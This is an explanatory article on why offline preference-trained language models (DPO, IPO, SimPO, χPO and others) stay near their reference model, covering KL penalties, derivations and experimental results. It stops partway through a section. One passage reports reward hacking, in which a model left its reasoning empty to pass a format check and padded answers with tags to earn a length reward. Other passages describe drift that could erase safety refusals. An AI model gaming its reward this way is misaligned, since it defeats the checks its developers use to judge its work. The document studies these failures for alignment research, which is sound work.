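# What keeps offline preference-trained models close to their starting distribution

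## What does offline preference training do, and what does staying close mean?

Offline preference training adjusts a language model using a stored set of comparisons between responses. Each comparison, or preference pair, contains a prompt, a response that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. The judge may be a person or another model. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. "Offline" means that all the responses exist before training starts, so the model generates none during training. The method's appeal is largely practical, because developers avoid the heavy computation of sampling from the model during training, as Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Generalized Preference Optimization*.

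The starting model already has skills, and often safety training, that the new comparisons don't cover, so developers usually want the trained model to stay close to it. The idea of closeness comes from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and is easiest to explain there.

### The older recipe and its penalty

RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on good responses, raising the log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). They then freeze one copy of the result as the reference model, π_ref, and keep training another copy, the policy, π_θ. Each defines a probability distribution over responses *y* to a prompt *x*.

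Next, the starting model writes pairs of responses and people choose between them. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns the choices into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

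A gap of zero gives even odds, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. A second network, the reward model, learns scores that make the recorded choices likely. Finally the policy writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise reward minus β times KL:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

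The KL divergence here is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the policy's responses. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from them can get high scores that don't reflect the quality of its responses. Without the penalty, the policy can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, also list catastrophic forgetting, the loss of things the model learned earlier, among the problems the penalty should limit.

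### From the penalty to the DPO loss

The objective above has an exact solution. For any reward function, the best policy is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With a large β the exponential is nearly flat and the best policy is almost the reference model. With a small β it piles probability onto the top-scoring responses. The term *Z(x)* makes the probabilities sum to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible response. DPO gets around this with some algebra. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

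$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, and *Z(x)* is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of π* and taking the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices yields the DPO loss, where *y_w* is the preferred ("winning") response and *y_l* the rejected ("losing") one:

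$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here ρ(*y*) is a response's log-ratio to the reference model. Training no longer uses a reward model or sampling. The gradient of this loss raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with a weight that shrinks as the preferred response's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. At the start both log-ratios are zero and the weight is one half. With β = 1 the weight falls to 0.12 once the gap between the log-ratios reaches 2, while with β = 0.1 the gap has to reach 20. A larger β should therefore keep the policy closer to the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the model could degenerate.

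The derivation shows that two problems have the same best solution, but it doesn't guarantee that a real training run stays near the reference model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that the restraint can vanish when the recorded preferences are unanimous.

### Three things that "no KL term" can mean

The DPO loss contains no explicit KL term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the reference model. IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed, also builds the penalty into the loss. It replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error, so that training aims for a set gap between the log-ratios instead of an ever larger one.

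Other methods use no reference model. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) scores a response by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the preferred response higher than the rejected one by at least a fixed amount γ. Its β only scales the scores and doesn't set the strength of a KL penalty. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) starts with an ordinary supervised loss and adds a term that compares the odds of the two responses.

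Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (CPO), started from DPO and made the reference model uniform, so its probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses cancel. They then added a constraint to keep the policy near the distribution of preferred data, which reduces to a supervised loss term. CPO therefore anchors the policy to the preferred data rather than to the starting model. The translations in their dataset came from GPT-4 and human translators as well as from the model being trained, so staying close to the preferred ones may well move the model away from its starting distribution.

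Online reinforcement learning is sometimes run without a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for reasoning models, drops the penalty on the grounds that such models move far from their starting point anyway. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a different reason, which is that the penalty is usually used when a learned reward model does the scoring, whereas a program can check a maths answer directly. But *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and that a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented it.

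Results of this kind provide little evidence about DPO or SimPO, which train offline. An online policy keeps generating new responses and receiving rewards for them, so it can discover responses that no stored dataset contains. Offline training scores only the responses in its dataset. It can still shift probability onto other responses, but it gets no feedback about them.

The table, adapted from a comparison by Meng and colleagues, lists the main offline losses. In it, *s* is the policy's log-probability of a response, *s̄* is *s* divided by the number of tokens, and Δ is the log-ratio of policy to reference-model probability for the preferred response minus the same log-ratio for the rejected response. For ORPO, *o* is the log-odds, log(*p*/(1−*p*)), with *p* = exp(*s̄*). RRHF and SLiC-HF are ranking losses, which stop widening the gap between the two responses once the preferred one scores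 far enough above the rejected one.

| Method | Loss on one pair | Reference model | Supervised term | Fixed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ | yes | no | no |
| IPO | $(\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2\tau})^2$ | yes | no | yes, 1/(2τ) |
| RRHF | $\max(0,\ \bar s_l - \bar s_w) - \lambda s_w$ | no | yes | no |
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\ \delta - s_w + s_l) - \lambda s_w$ | no | yes | yes, δ |
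| CPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta s_w - \beta s_l) - \lambda s_w$ | no | yes | no |
| ORPO | $-\bar s_w - \lambda\log\sigma(o_w - o_l)$ | no | yes | no |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\bar s_w - \beta\bar s_l - \gamma)$ | no | no | yes, γ |

SimPO is the only one of these methods with neither a reference model nor a supervised term. Tang and colleagues analyse a version of SLiC-HF with reference log-ratios and no supervised term, so a finding about "SLiC" depends on which version the researchers ran.

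### Measuring the distance

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so "distance from the reference model" has two readings:

$$\text{reverse: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] \qquad \text{forward: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Reverse KL, which the RLHF objective uses, averages over the responses the policy now writes, while forward KL averages over those the reference model would have written. Roughly speaking, reverse KL is more sensitive to styles that training adds, and forward KL to styles it removes. Suppose the reference model produces an odd style of response one time in a thousand, and training raises that to one time in two. Reverse KL is then about 2.8 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), but forward KL is only 0.7, because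 the odd style almost never appears in the reference model's samples. If the reference model instead splits its responses evenly between two styles and training cuts one of them to 1%, reverse KL is 0.6 and forward KL is 1.6.

Nobody can compute forward or reverse KL exactly for a modern language model, because each is an average over every possible string. The simple estimate of reverse KL samples responses from the policy and averages the log-ratio. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains that this estimate is right on average but noisy, and can be negative even though the true value never is. Another popular estimator, K3, averages *u* − 1 − log *u*, where *u* is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. It has the same expected value and is never negative. K2, which averages half the squared log-ratio,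 does not have the right expected value (*EMA Policy Gradient*, 2026). Amini and colleagues propose computing the KL between the two next-token distributions exactly at each step of a sampled response, which is never noisier than the simple estimate. Estimating forward KL requires sampling from the reference model and inverting the ratio (*Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, 2026).

A good estimate of the distance can still make a bad penalty. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), RLHF traditionally subtracts the KL estimate from the reward, while GRPO, a popular algorithm for reasoning models, adds it to the loss. Shah and colleagues found that the simple log-ratio estimate has an expected gradient of zero when it is in the loss, so on average the penalty doesn't move the policy in any direction. Reporting that a KL penalty was used is therefore not enough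 to show that it kept the model close to its starting distribution.

Offline studies have a further problem because the responses readily available for measurement are the stored ones. Meng and colleagues measured KL on preferred responses from a held-out set. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that if the reference model had supervised training on the preferred responses, those responses stand in for its own samples, and the average log-ratio of reference to policy approximates forward KL. If the stored responses came from elsewhere, the average is not a KL divergence in either direction, and it can be negative when training has made those responses more probable. In both cases, the average barely changes if the policy picks up a new habit that is absent from the stored responses.

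The same mismatch affects the penalty that keeps the model close to the reference. Tang and colleagues show that, near the starting point, offline losses with a reference model act like a squared penalty on deviations from the reference, measured on the stored responses. The gradient of reverse KL comes from the same kind of squared penalty, but averaged over the policy's own samples. In a toy example with mixtures of Gaussians, they found points far from the reference that were local minima of the stored-data penalty but not of the KL divergence.

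Sequence KL also grows with the length of the response, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. A policy that differs from the reference model by 0.05 nats per token makes a typical token about 5% more probable. That difference adds up to 1.5 nats over 30 tokens and 15 nats over 300, at which point a typical response is about three million times more probable under the policy than under the reference model. A model that only learns to write longer answers will show a larger sequence KL, so figures from different papers cannot be compared without knowing whether each is per token or per response. The per-token average does not show how the difference is spread across tokens. The same 15 nats could come from three tokens at 5 nats each, and the opening tokens of a response can decide whether it is a refusal.

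### What can go wrong

Drift is the policy's movement away from the starting model. It isn't harmful in itself, since a policy has to move to learn anything. On a summarisation task, Rafailov and colleagues found that quality, as GPT-4 judged it, first rose and then fell as KL divergence from the starting model grew.

The falling part of that curve is over-optimization, in which further training improves the training measure while true quality declines. Offline methods have no separate reward model, so the training measure is the loss, or the margin by which the policy ranks the preferred response higher. Because that measure keeps improving, detecting the decline requires an outside judge.

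Many papers treat "reward hacking" as a synonym for over-optimization, but the term is more useful when reserved for cases where a policy earns its score by exploiting a flaw in the measure. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* gives an example from online training. The model learned to leave its reasoning section empty and give only an answer, which satisfied the format check. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model padded some responses with extra formatting tags. Over-optimization can also have other causes, such as overfitting to a small dataset.

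Capability loss is a decline in a skill the model already had. *APO* (2025) compares online training with and without the KL penalty on a model that reasons about images. Without the penalty, the model scored higher at most training steps on a visual maths benchmark, but then began to decline while the penalised model kept improving. The unpenalised model also did consistently worse on general benchmarks. *APO* attributes these losses to forgetting as the model moved further from the reference model. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

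These outcomes can occur separately. DAPO's reasoning models drift a long way and get better at maths. A model can also lose a skill with hardly any measured drift, because KL is an average over some set of prompts. If those prompts are everyday chat questions, the average won't show that the model has lost the ability to write Welsh or to refuse a dangerous request.

This should worry anyone who runs preference training on a safety-trained model to make it a better conversationalist. The pairs may contain no dangerous requests, and then nothing in them rewards refusing. The only trace of the earlier safety training in a DPO loss is the reference model's probabilities, which the loss uses only for the stored responses. SimPO's loss contains no trace of that training. Yet Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's KL from the reference model stayed reasonably small, so a penalty can't be the only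 thing keeping these models close to their starting distribution.

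## How firmly does a reference model inside the loss hold the policy?

As Azar and colleagues present it, the original proof that DPO matches KL-penalised training describes the final policy only if the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly and the optimiser reaches the global minimum of the loss. Tang and colleagues proved a more general version for any loss that trains a reward model on the difference between two rewards. If β times a log-ratio replaces each reward, the policy at the global minimum is the KL-regularised optimum for the reward model that the original loss would have produced. The proof is a change of variables, so it covers IPO and SLiC as well as DPO.

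DPO's equivalence to KL-regularised reward maximisation limits drift less than it seems to. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves a lemma that any policy is the exact KL-regularised optimum for some reward, namely β times the policy's log-ratio to the reference model. This is true even of a policy that has drifted very far from the reference, so the equivalence restrains the policy only if something keeps the implied reward within bounds.

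To hold the policy near the reference model, the loss also needs data on every response that the reference model could produce. When Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a single minimum, they assume that the stored responses and the reference model cover the same set. Real datasets contain only a handful of responses per prompt. If the data compare only responses A and B, the loss fixes the ratio between their probabilities but leaves the probability of a third response C free, so very different policies can have equal loss. In that case, the policy stays near the reference model because training starts there and the optimiser takes small steps, not because of the loss.

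### A squared penalty on stored pairs

Because training begins at the reference model, the shape of the loss near that point is a better guide to a real run than the global minimum. Tang and colleagues write each loss as a function *f* of βΔ, where Δ is again the gap between the two log-ratios. DPO uses log(1 + e^(−βΔ)), IPO uses (βΔ − 1)² and SLiC uses max(0, 1 − βΔ). For a smooth *f*, a Taylor expansion around Δ = 0 gives

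$$\mathbb{E}[f(\beta\Delta)] \;\approx\; f(0) \;+\; f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta] \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$$

The slope *f*′(0) is negative, so the middle term falls as the gap widens in favour of the preferred response. The last term restrains the policy because it grows with the square of the gap and is smallest when the policy and the reference model agree about the pair.

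On a single pair, the two terms balance at

$$\Delta^{*} = \frac{|f'(0)|}{f''(0)\,\beta}$$

For IPO, the slope is −2 and the curvature is 2, so the balance is at 1/β. For DPO, they are −1/2 and 1/4, so it is at 2/β. With β = 0.1, the gaps are 10 and 20 nats. A gap of 10 nats multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 22,000, and a gap of 20 multiplies them by about 485 million. These gaps are totals over whole responses. If both responses have 200 tokens and each accounts for half of a 20-nat gap, the average change is only 0.05 nats per token.

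DPO therefore needs about twice IPO's β for the same restraint near the start, but this rule depends on how each paper defines β. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the IPO loss so that the target gap is 1/(2β), while *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) multiplies the KL term by 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. It is therefore safer to check the formula before copying a value of β from one paper to another.

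The gradients show why this restraint matches a KL penalty only on the policy's own samples. For reverse KL, the gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

The gradient of the squared penalty on a pair is Δ times the difference between the two responses' log-probability gradients. If both responses were independent samples from the current policy, the cross terms would average to zero and the average gradient would be proportional to the KL gradient. This doesn't hold for stored pairs. A KL penalty on fresh samples would start to suppress a new behavior, such as flattery, as soon as it appeared, but the stored-pair penalty has no term for it. Because Δ is a difference, the stored-pair penalty is also zero when both responses have lost the same amount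 of log-probability.

### When the gap is already wide

The quadratic approximation gets worse as training proceeds. For DPO, it puts the balance at βΔ = 2, where the true gradient still has about a quarter of its initial weight. Training therefore keeps widening the gap, though more slowly, and never reaches a stopping point if the dataset always prefers the same response. IPO's gradient changes sign at a gap of 1/β, so further training narrows any gap larger than that. SLiC's hinge loss goes flat at 1/β, after which the pair no longer affects training.

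Tang and colleagues show the difference with a bandit, a toy problem in which a policy only chooses among a few options. The reference model gives each of three responses a probability of one third. In the data, response 1 always beats 2 and 3, and response 2 always beats 3. With β = 1, the DPO policy converged on response 1 alone, while the squared and hinge losses kept response 1's probability closer to one third. At the minimum of the squared loss, which can be worked out by hand, the three responses have probabilities of about 56%, 29% and 15%.

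DPO's slowdown still limits drift to some extent. With plain gradient descent on a single pair, each tenfold increase in the number of steps eventually adds about 2.3/β to the gap, which is 23 nats when β is 0.1 and 2.3 nats when β is 1. So β affects how fast the policy drifts even when it can't change where the policy ends up. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale updates by the recent size of the gradient, would weaken the slowdown.

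### Unanimous preferences

Azar and colleagues argue that real datasets often resemble a bandit with no disagreement in its data. If everyone prefers one response to another, Bradley-Terry can fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward. The KL-regularised solution then gives the losing response a probability of zero, whatever the penalty coefficient, because the penalty for ruling it out is finite and the gain in reward is infinite.

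The table gives the gap Δ that minimises the expected loss on one pair when β is 0.1.

| Share of judges who prefer the winner | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 9.8 |
| 99.9% | 69 | 10.0 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 |

Small samples make the problem worse. If 80% of people would prefer a response, three judges will all choose it about half the time. Datasets commonly record only one verdict per pair, which makes every pair look unanimous.

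Azar and colleagues think the older method suffered less from this because its reward model never fits the data perfectly. Developers regularise the reward model, so it assigns finite rewards even to unanimous pairs, and the KL penalty can still offset them. DPO skips the reward model and loses that accidental protection. This is a good explanation, but the paper's experiments use small bandits, and a language model can't fit each pair separately as a bandit can. Two similar prompts with opposite verdicts pull the same parameters in opposite directions, which has roughly the same effect as disagreement between judges. Tang and colleagues also expect logistic losses to behave reasonably well in practice, because preferences are almost never deterministic. That is true of people's underlying preferences, but much less true of a dataset that records one verdict per pair.

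IPO avoids the infinite reward by using a win rate, the chance that a response beats one drawn from the stored pool. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the odds between two responses at IPO's optimum can differ from those under the reference model by at most a factor of e^(1/τ), where τ is the coefficient on the KL penalty. With τ = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, so the limit is loose. How far the optimum moves within that limit depends on the pool. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* makes explicit that the distribution of comparison responses is part of IPO's objective. If the pool contains only terrible answers, every decent answer wins nearly all the time, the rewards are nearly equal, and the optimum stays close to the reference model. A stronger pool can move the optimum further with the same τ.

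Limiting how far a policy changes on the stored preference pairs does not necessarily preserve its behaviour on other prompts. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that both DPO and IPO reduced accuracy on a commonsense test and two maths tests after training on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about dialogue. Accuracy was maintained with the paper's own method, which adds an explicit KL term computed off-policy. IPO's squared loss may have stopped the gaps on the stored pairs from growing without limit, but those pairs didn't include the maths problems.

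### How well the stored penalty tracks KL

Tang and colleagues tested the relation between the reverse KL and the squared penalty on stored pairs by training 700-million-parameter models on a summarisation task with a range of β values. The two rose together when β was large and the penalty stayed low, but when β was small, the penalty grew quickly and was much less closely related to KL.

Even where KL and the stored penalty moved together, their scales differed. With the squared loss, KL rose from about 0.3 to 32 while the penalty rose from about 0.03 to 3. The paper describes this as an order of magnitude more variation in KL, which is right in absolute terms. In proportion, both grew about a hundredfold, so the penalty was a decent guide to the growth of KL in that range. However, a change in the penalty that looks small can accompany a large change in KL.

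In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether a better-behaved loss leads to a better model. They relabelled the training data with an 11-billion-parameter preference model and treated its judgments as ground truth, so they could measure quality by the same standard that produced the labels. They trained policies with six losses and many values of β for 20,000 steps, and evaluated them every 2,000 steps. As KL grew, quality rose and then fell. Quality peaked at a similar level and a similar KL for all six losses.

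The losses did best at different values of β, around 1 for the squared loss and mostly around 10 for DPO and several others. That difference is larger than the factor of two from the expansion, and the tails of the losses may explain some of it. Within DPO, the right β also depended on the length of the run. A β of 0.01 easily led to large KL and poor summaries, while a β of 100 held the policy so close to the reference that it was hard to improve. Between those extremes, runs with neighbouring values of β passed through similar combinations of KL and quality at different times, so a developer can partly make up for a low β by stopping sooner.

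Choosing the right loss does not seem to be enough to hold a policy near the reference model. At small β, where drift is greatest, the losses had almost the same median KL, and the squared loss kept KL lower only when β was large. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that, when regularisation is weak, the penalty computed on stored data correlates only weakly with KL. When they trained on the original human labels and had another language model judge 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally well, and choosing a good β made more difference than choosing a loss.

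### Is KL too weak a penalty?

So far the criticism has been that offline losses enforce the KL penalty badly. Huang and colleagues argue that KL would be the wrong penalty even if a loss enforced it perfectly.

Preference data poorly covers responses that the reference model rarely produces, so a reward learned from that data can be badly wrong about them. A safe method should therefore limit how much probability the policy can move onto these responses. If rewards lie between 0 and *R*, the KL-regularised optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(*R*/β), which is about 22,000 when *R* = 1 and β = 0.1.

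One proposed penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of policy to reference probability, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. A response that becomes a thousand times more likely contributes 1,000 to the chi-squared average, but its log-ratio is only about 7. Up to a constant, the largest possible increase in a response's probability relative to the reference falls from a factor of exp(*R*/β) to 1 + *R*/β, or about 11 when *R*/β = 10. The chi-squared divergence also has a statistical basis, because it bounds how much the error of a reward model trained on the reference model's samples can grow on another policy's samples.

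Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the probability ratio *z*, χPO uses

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

and clips extreme values of the margin. Suppose a rejected response keeps its original probability and β is 0.1. To reach a margin of 2, DPO has to make the preferred response 485 million times more likely than it was under the reference model. χPO has to make it about 18 times more likely. When a response becomes less likely, however, log *z* dominates and χPO behaves much like DPO. The new penalty restrains probability increases far more than decreases, so a response can still almost disappear.

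The paper shows what can go wrong in an example with four possible responses and 100 preference pairs. The reference model chooses a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time, and a poor response the rest of the time. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, one rare response has a reward of 1, and the other two responses have a reward of 0. The learner is given all this except which rare response is the good one. Both rare responses have a fair chance of being absent from the data, and then the learner may pick the wrong one.

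With β = 0.1, the formulas give DPO a probability of about 60% on the worthless rare response and an average true reward of 0.20, below the reference model's 0.255. With the same β and the same wrong guess, χPO puts about 3% on that response and averages 0.47. Raising DPO's β to about 0.2 lifts its average to about 0.42, still below χPO's. Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the dataset covers the policy one hopes to match. DPO can need good coverage of every policy it might choose.

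The proof assumes that the stored responses came from the reference model, that the model class can represent the optimum, and that implied rewards stay within a limit. Many preference datasets violate the first assumption because their responses came from other models.

In a modest set of experiments, Huang and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with a baseline. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three runs.

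| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the standard setting, β = 0.05 for one epoch (a full pass through the data), χPO and DPO are practically tied. χPO does better when training is too long or β is too small, though at β = 0.05 it also gets worse by the fourth epoch. At the same β, the policy's KL from the reference model was much lower with χPO. This is expected, because χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty and so constrains the policy more. A fairer test would tune β separately for each method or compare them at equal KL. The table is good evidence that χPO tolerates bad settings, but weak evidence that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

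Even that evidence is in some doubt. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, used the same family of models and the same summarisation task, and report that they could not reproduce the χPO results. They give no details, so it's hard to know whether the problem lay in the method, the settings or the code. The theorem doesn't depend on the experiment, but a developer deciding whether to use χPO has only one set of results on a one-billion-parameter model and one report of a failure to reproduce them.

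### What the reference model contributes to each pair

Çağatan and Akgün also offer a more deflationary account of what the reference model does. The gap in the DPO loss can be rewritten as

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The last term comes from the reference model and stays fixed for each pair throughout training. It works like SimPO's margin γ, except that it varies from pair to pair. It affects how heavily a pair counts in an update, but not the direction in which the pair moves the parameters.

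Suppose training on a pair stops once Δ reaches 20. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 10 nats, the policy has to end up favouring the preferred one by 10. If the reference model already favours the preferred response by 10, the policy has to favour it by 30. The policy moves 20 nats in both cases. Without the reference term, and with everything else the same, the policy has to favour the preferred response by 20 in both cases, so it moves 30 nats on the pair it initially ranked wrongly and only 10 on the pair it ranked correctly. The reference model therefore evens out movement across pairs, and on pairs that the starting model already ranks correctly, it can cause more movement than a loss without it.

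Çağatan and Akgün found that the average reference term stayed within a fairly narrow range from batch to batch during DPO training on Pythia-1B. They suggest that in offline training the reference model may mainly supply a bounded margin and exert little control over the overall distribution. In their view, the reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent over-optimization, which depends on how learning rate, margin and model capacity interact. The algebra supports part of this, but the measurement is weaker evidence because batch averages can hide large differences between individual pairs, which a fixed margin can't adapt to.

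### Adjusting β for each pair

If the reference model acts pair by pair, a single β for the whole dataset looks crude. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) propose ε-DPO, which sets β separately for each pair.

For each pair, the method estimates what the policy would look like if training had used a slightly smaller or larger β. It does this without training extra models, by moving the current model's raw next-token scores a little further from the reference model's scores to imitate a smaller β, or a little closer to imitate a larger one. It then checks how well each version separates the preferred response from the rejected one. If separation improves steadily as β falls, the pair gets the smaller value; if it improves steadily as β rises, the pair gets the larger one; otherwise β stays the same. With ε = 0.01, a β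 of 0.1 could become 0.099 or 0.101. The average of these values over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step, so small changes can accumulate. The check adds little computation because DPO already has to compute the reference model's scores.

Lee and colleagues report that ε-DPO outperformed DPO and most of its variants on three chatbot benchmarks. On a dialogue dataset, it also gave a better trade-off between KL and win rate than TR-DPO, which periodically updates the reference model. These results suggest that some pairs benefit from a weaker restraint and others from a stronger one. But the estimate assumes the current policy is already optimal for the current β, which is doubtful midway through training. The rule also depends on how well the model separates stored responses, so it cannot detect drift in responses outside the dataset.

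### Comparing internal states instead of probabilities

In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question using token probabilities to measure the distance between the policy and the reference model. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" mean nearly the same thing but share no words, while "Hit there" differs from "Hi there" by one letter and means something else. Their method, GANPO, therefore compares the models' internal states.

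At each training step, GANPO runs the stored responses through both the policy and the frozen reference model and takes the activations from their final layers. Two small networks called discriminators, one for preferred responses and one for rejected responses, learn to tell the policy's activations from the reference model's. The policy trains on its usual preference loss plus a term that makes its activations harder to distinguish from the reference model's. Developers can add this term to DPO or to SimPO, which otherwise uses no reference model.

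GANPO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares chatbot answers, from 27.8% to 29.7% for a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 32.3% to 33.9% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The gains with SimPO were 0.7 and 2.2 points. Answer lengths barely changed, so longer answers don't explain the improvement. The gains are small, though, and the table has no error margins.

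The larger effect appeared when sampling was more random. As the sampling temperature rose from 0 to 1, DPO's accuracy on a test of following precise instructions fell by nearly 20%, while GANPO's fell less. On tests of maths, knowledge, reasoning and factual accuracy, the two methods scored within half a point of each other. DPO hadn't lowered scores on any of those four tests, so they provide little evidence of whether GANPO prevents such losses.

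Only a discriminator built as a transformer that processed the whole sequence improved on plain DPO. A simple neural network did no better than DPO, and a fixed squared-error comparison of the activations, the most direct way to keep them close, lowered the length-controlled win rate slightly below DPO's. These results make it hard to attribute the gains to closeness alone, because the discriminators also learn to separate good responses from bad ones and may pass some of that information to the policy. GANPO's activations also come from stored responses, so, as with DPO, a new behavior that never appears in the dataset adds nothing directly to the penalty.

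## Why can both responses in a pair become less likely?

DPO training often makes both the preferred and the rejected response less probable. The loss can keep falling while this happens because it depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, not on their common level. The same is true of IPO and the version of SLiC with a reference model. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this property likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*.

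Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The dataset includes the first as the preferred response and the second as the rejected one, but doesn't include the third.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.727 | 0.073 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| Policy B | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.956 | 1.39 |

Both policies make the preferred response ten times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same gap of 2.3 nats and the same DPO loss. Policy A moves probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, while policy B almost never produces either. The minimum reverse KL from the reference model for any policy with this gap is about 0.30 nats, and A is close to that minimum. Changing β doesn't favour A, because β multiplies the same gap for both policies.

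*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss goes down. The paper calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### Many policies with the same loss

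In their study of over-optimization, Rafailov and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole datasets. Give every combination of prompt and response its own coordinate, and write each stored comparison as a row with +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Stacking the rows gives a matrix *Q*, and the loss depends on the policy only through

$$Q\,(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

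Adding any vector *u* in the null space of *Q* (that is, *Qu* = 0) to the log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged.

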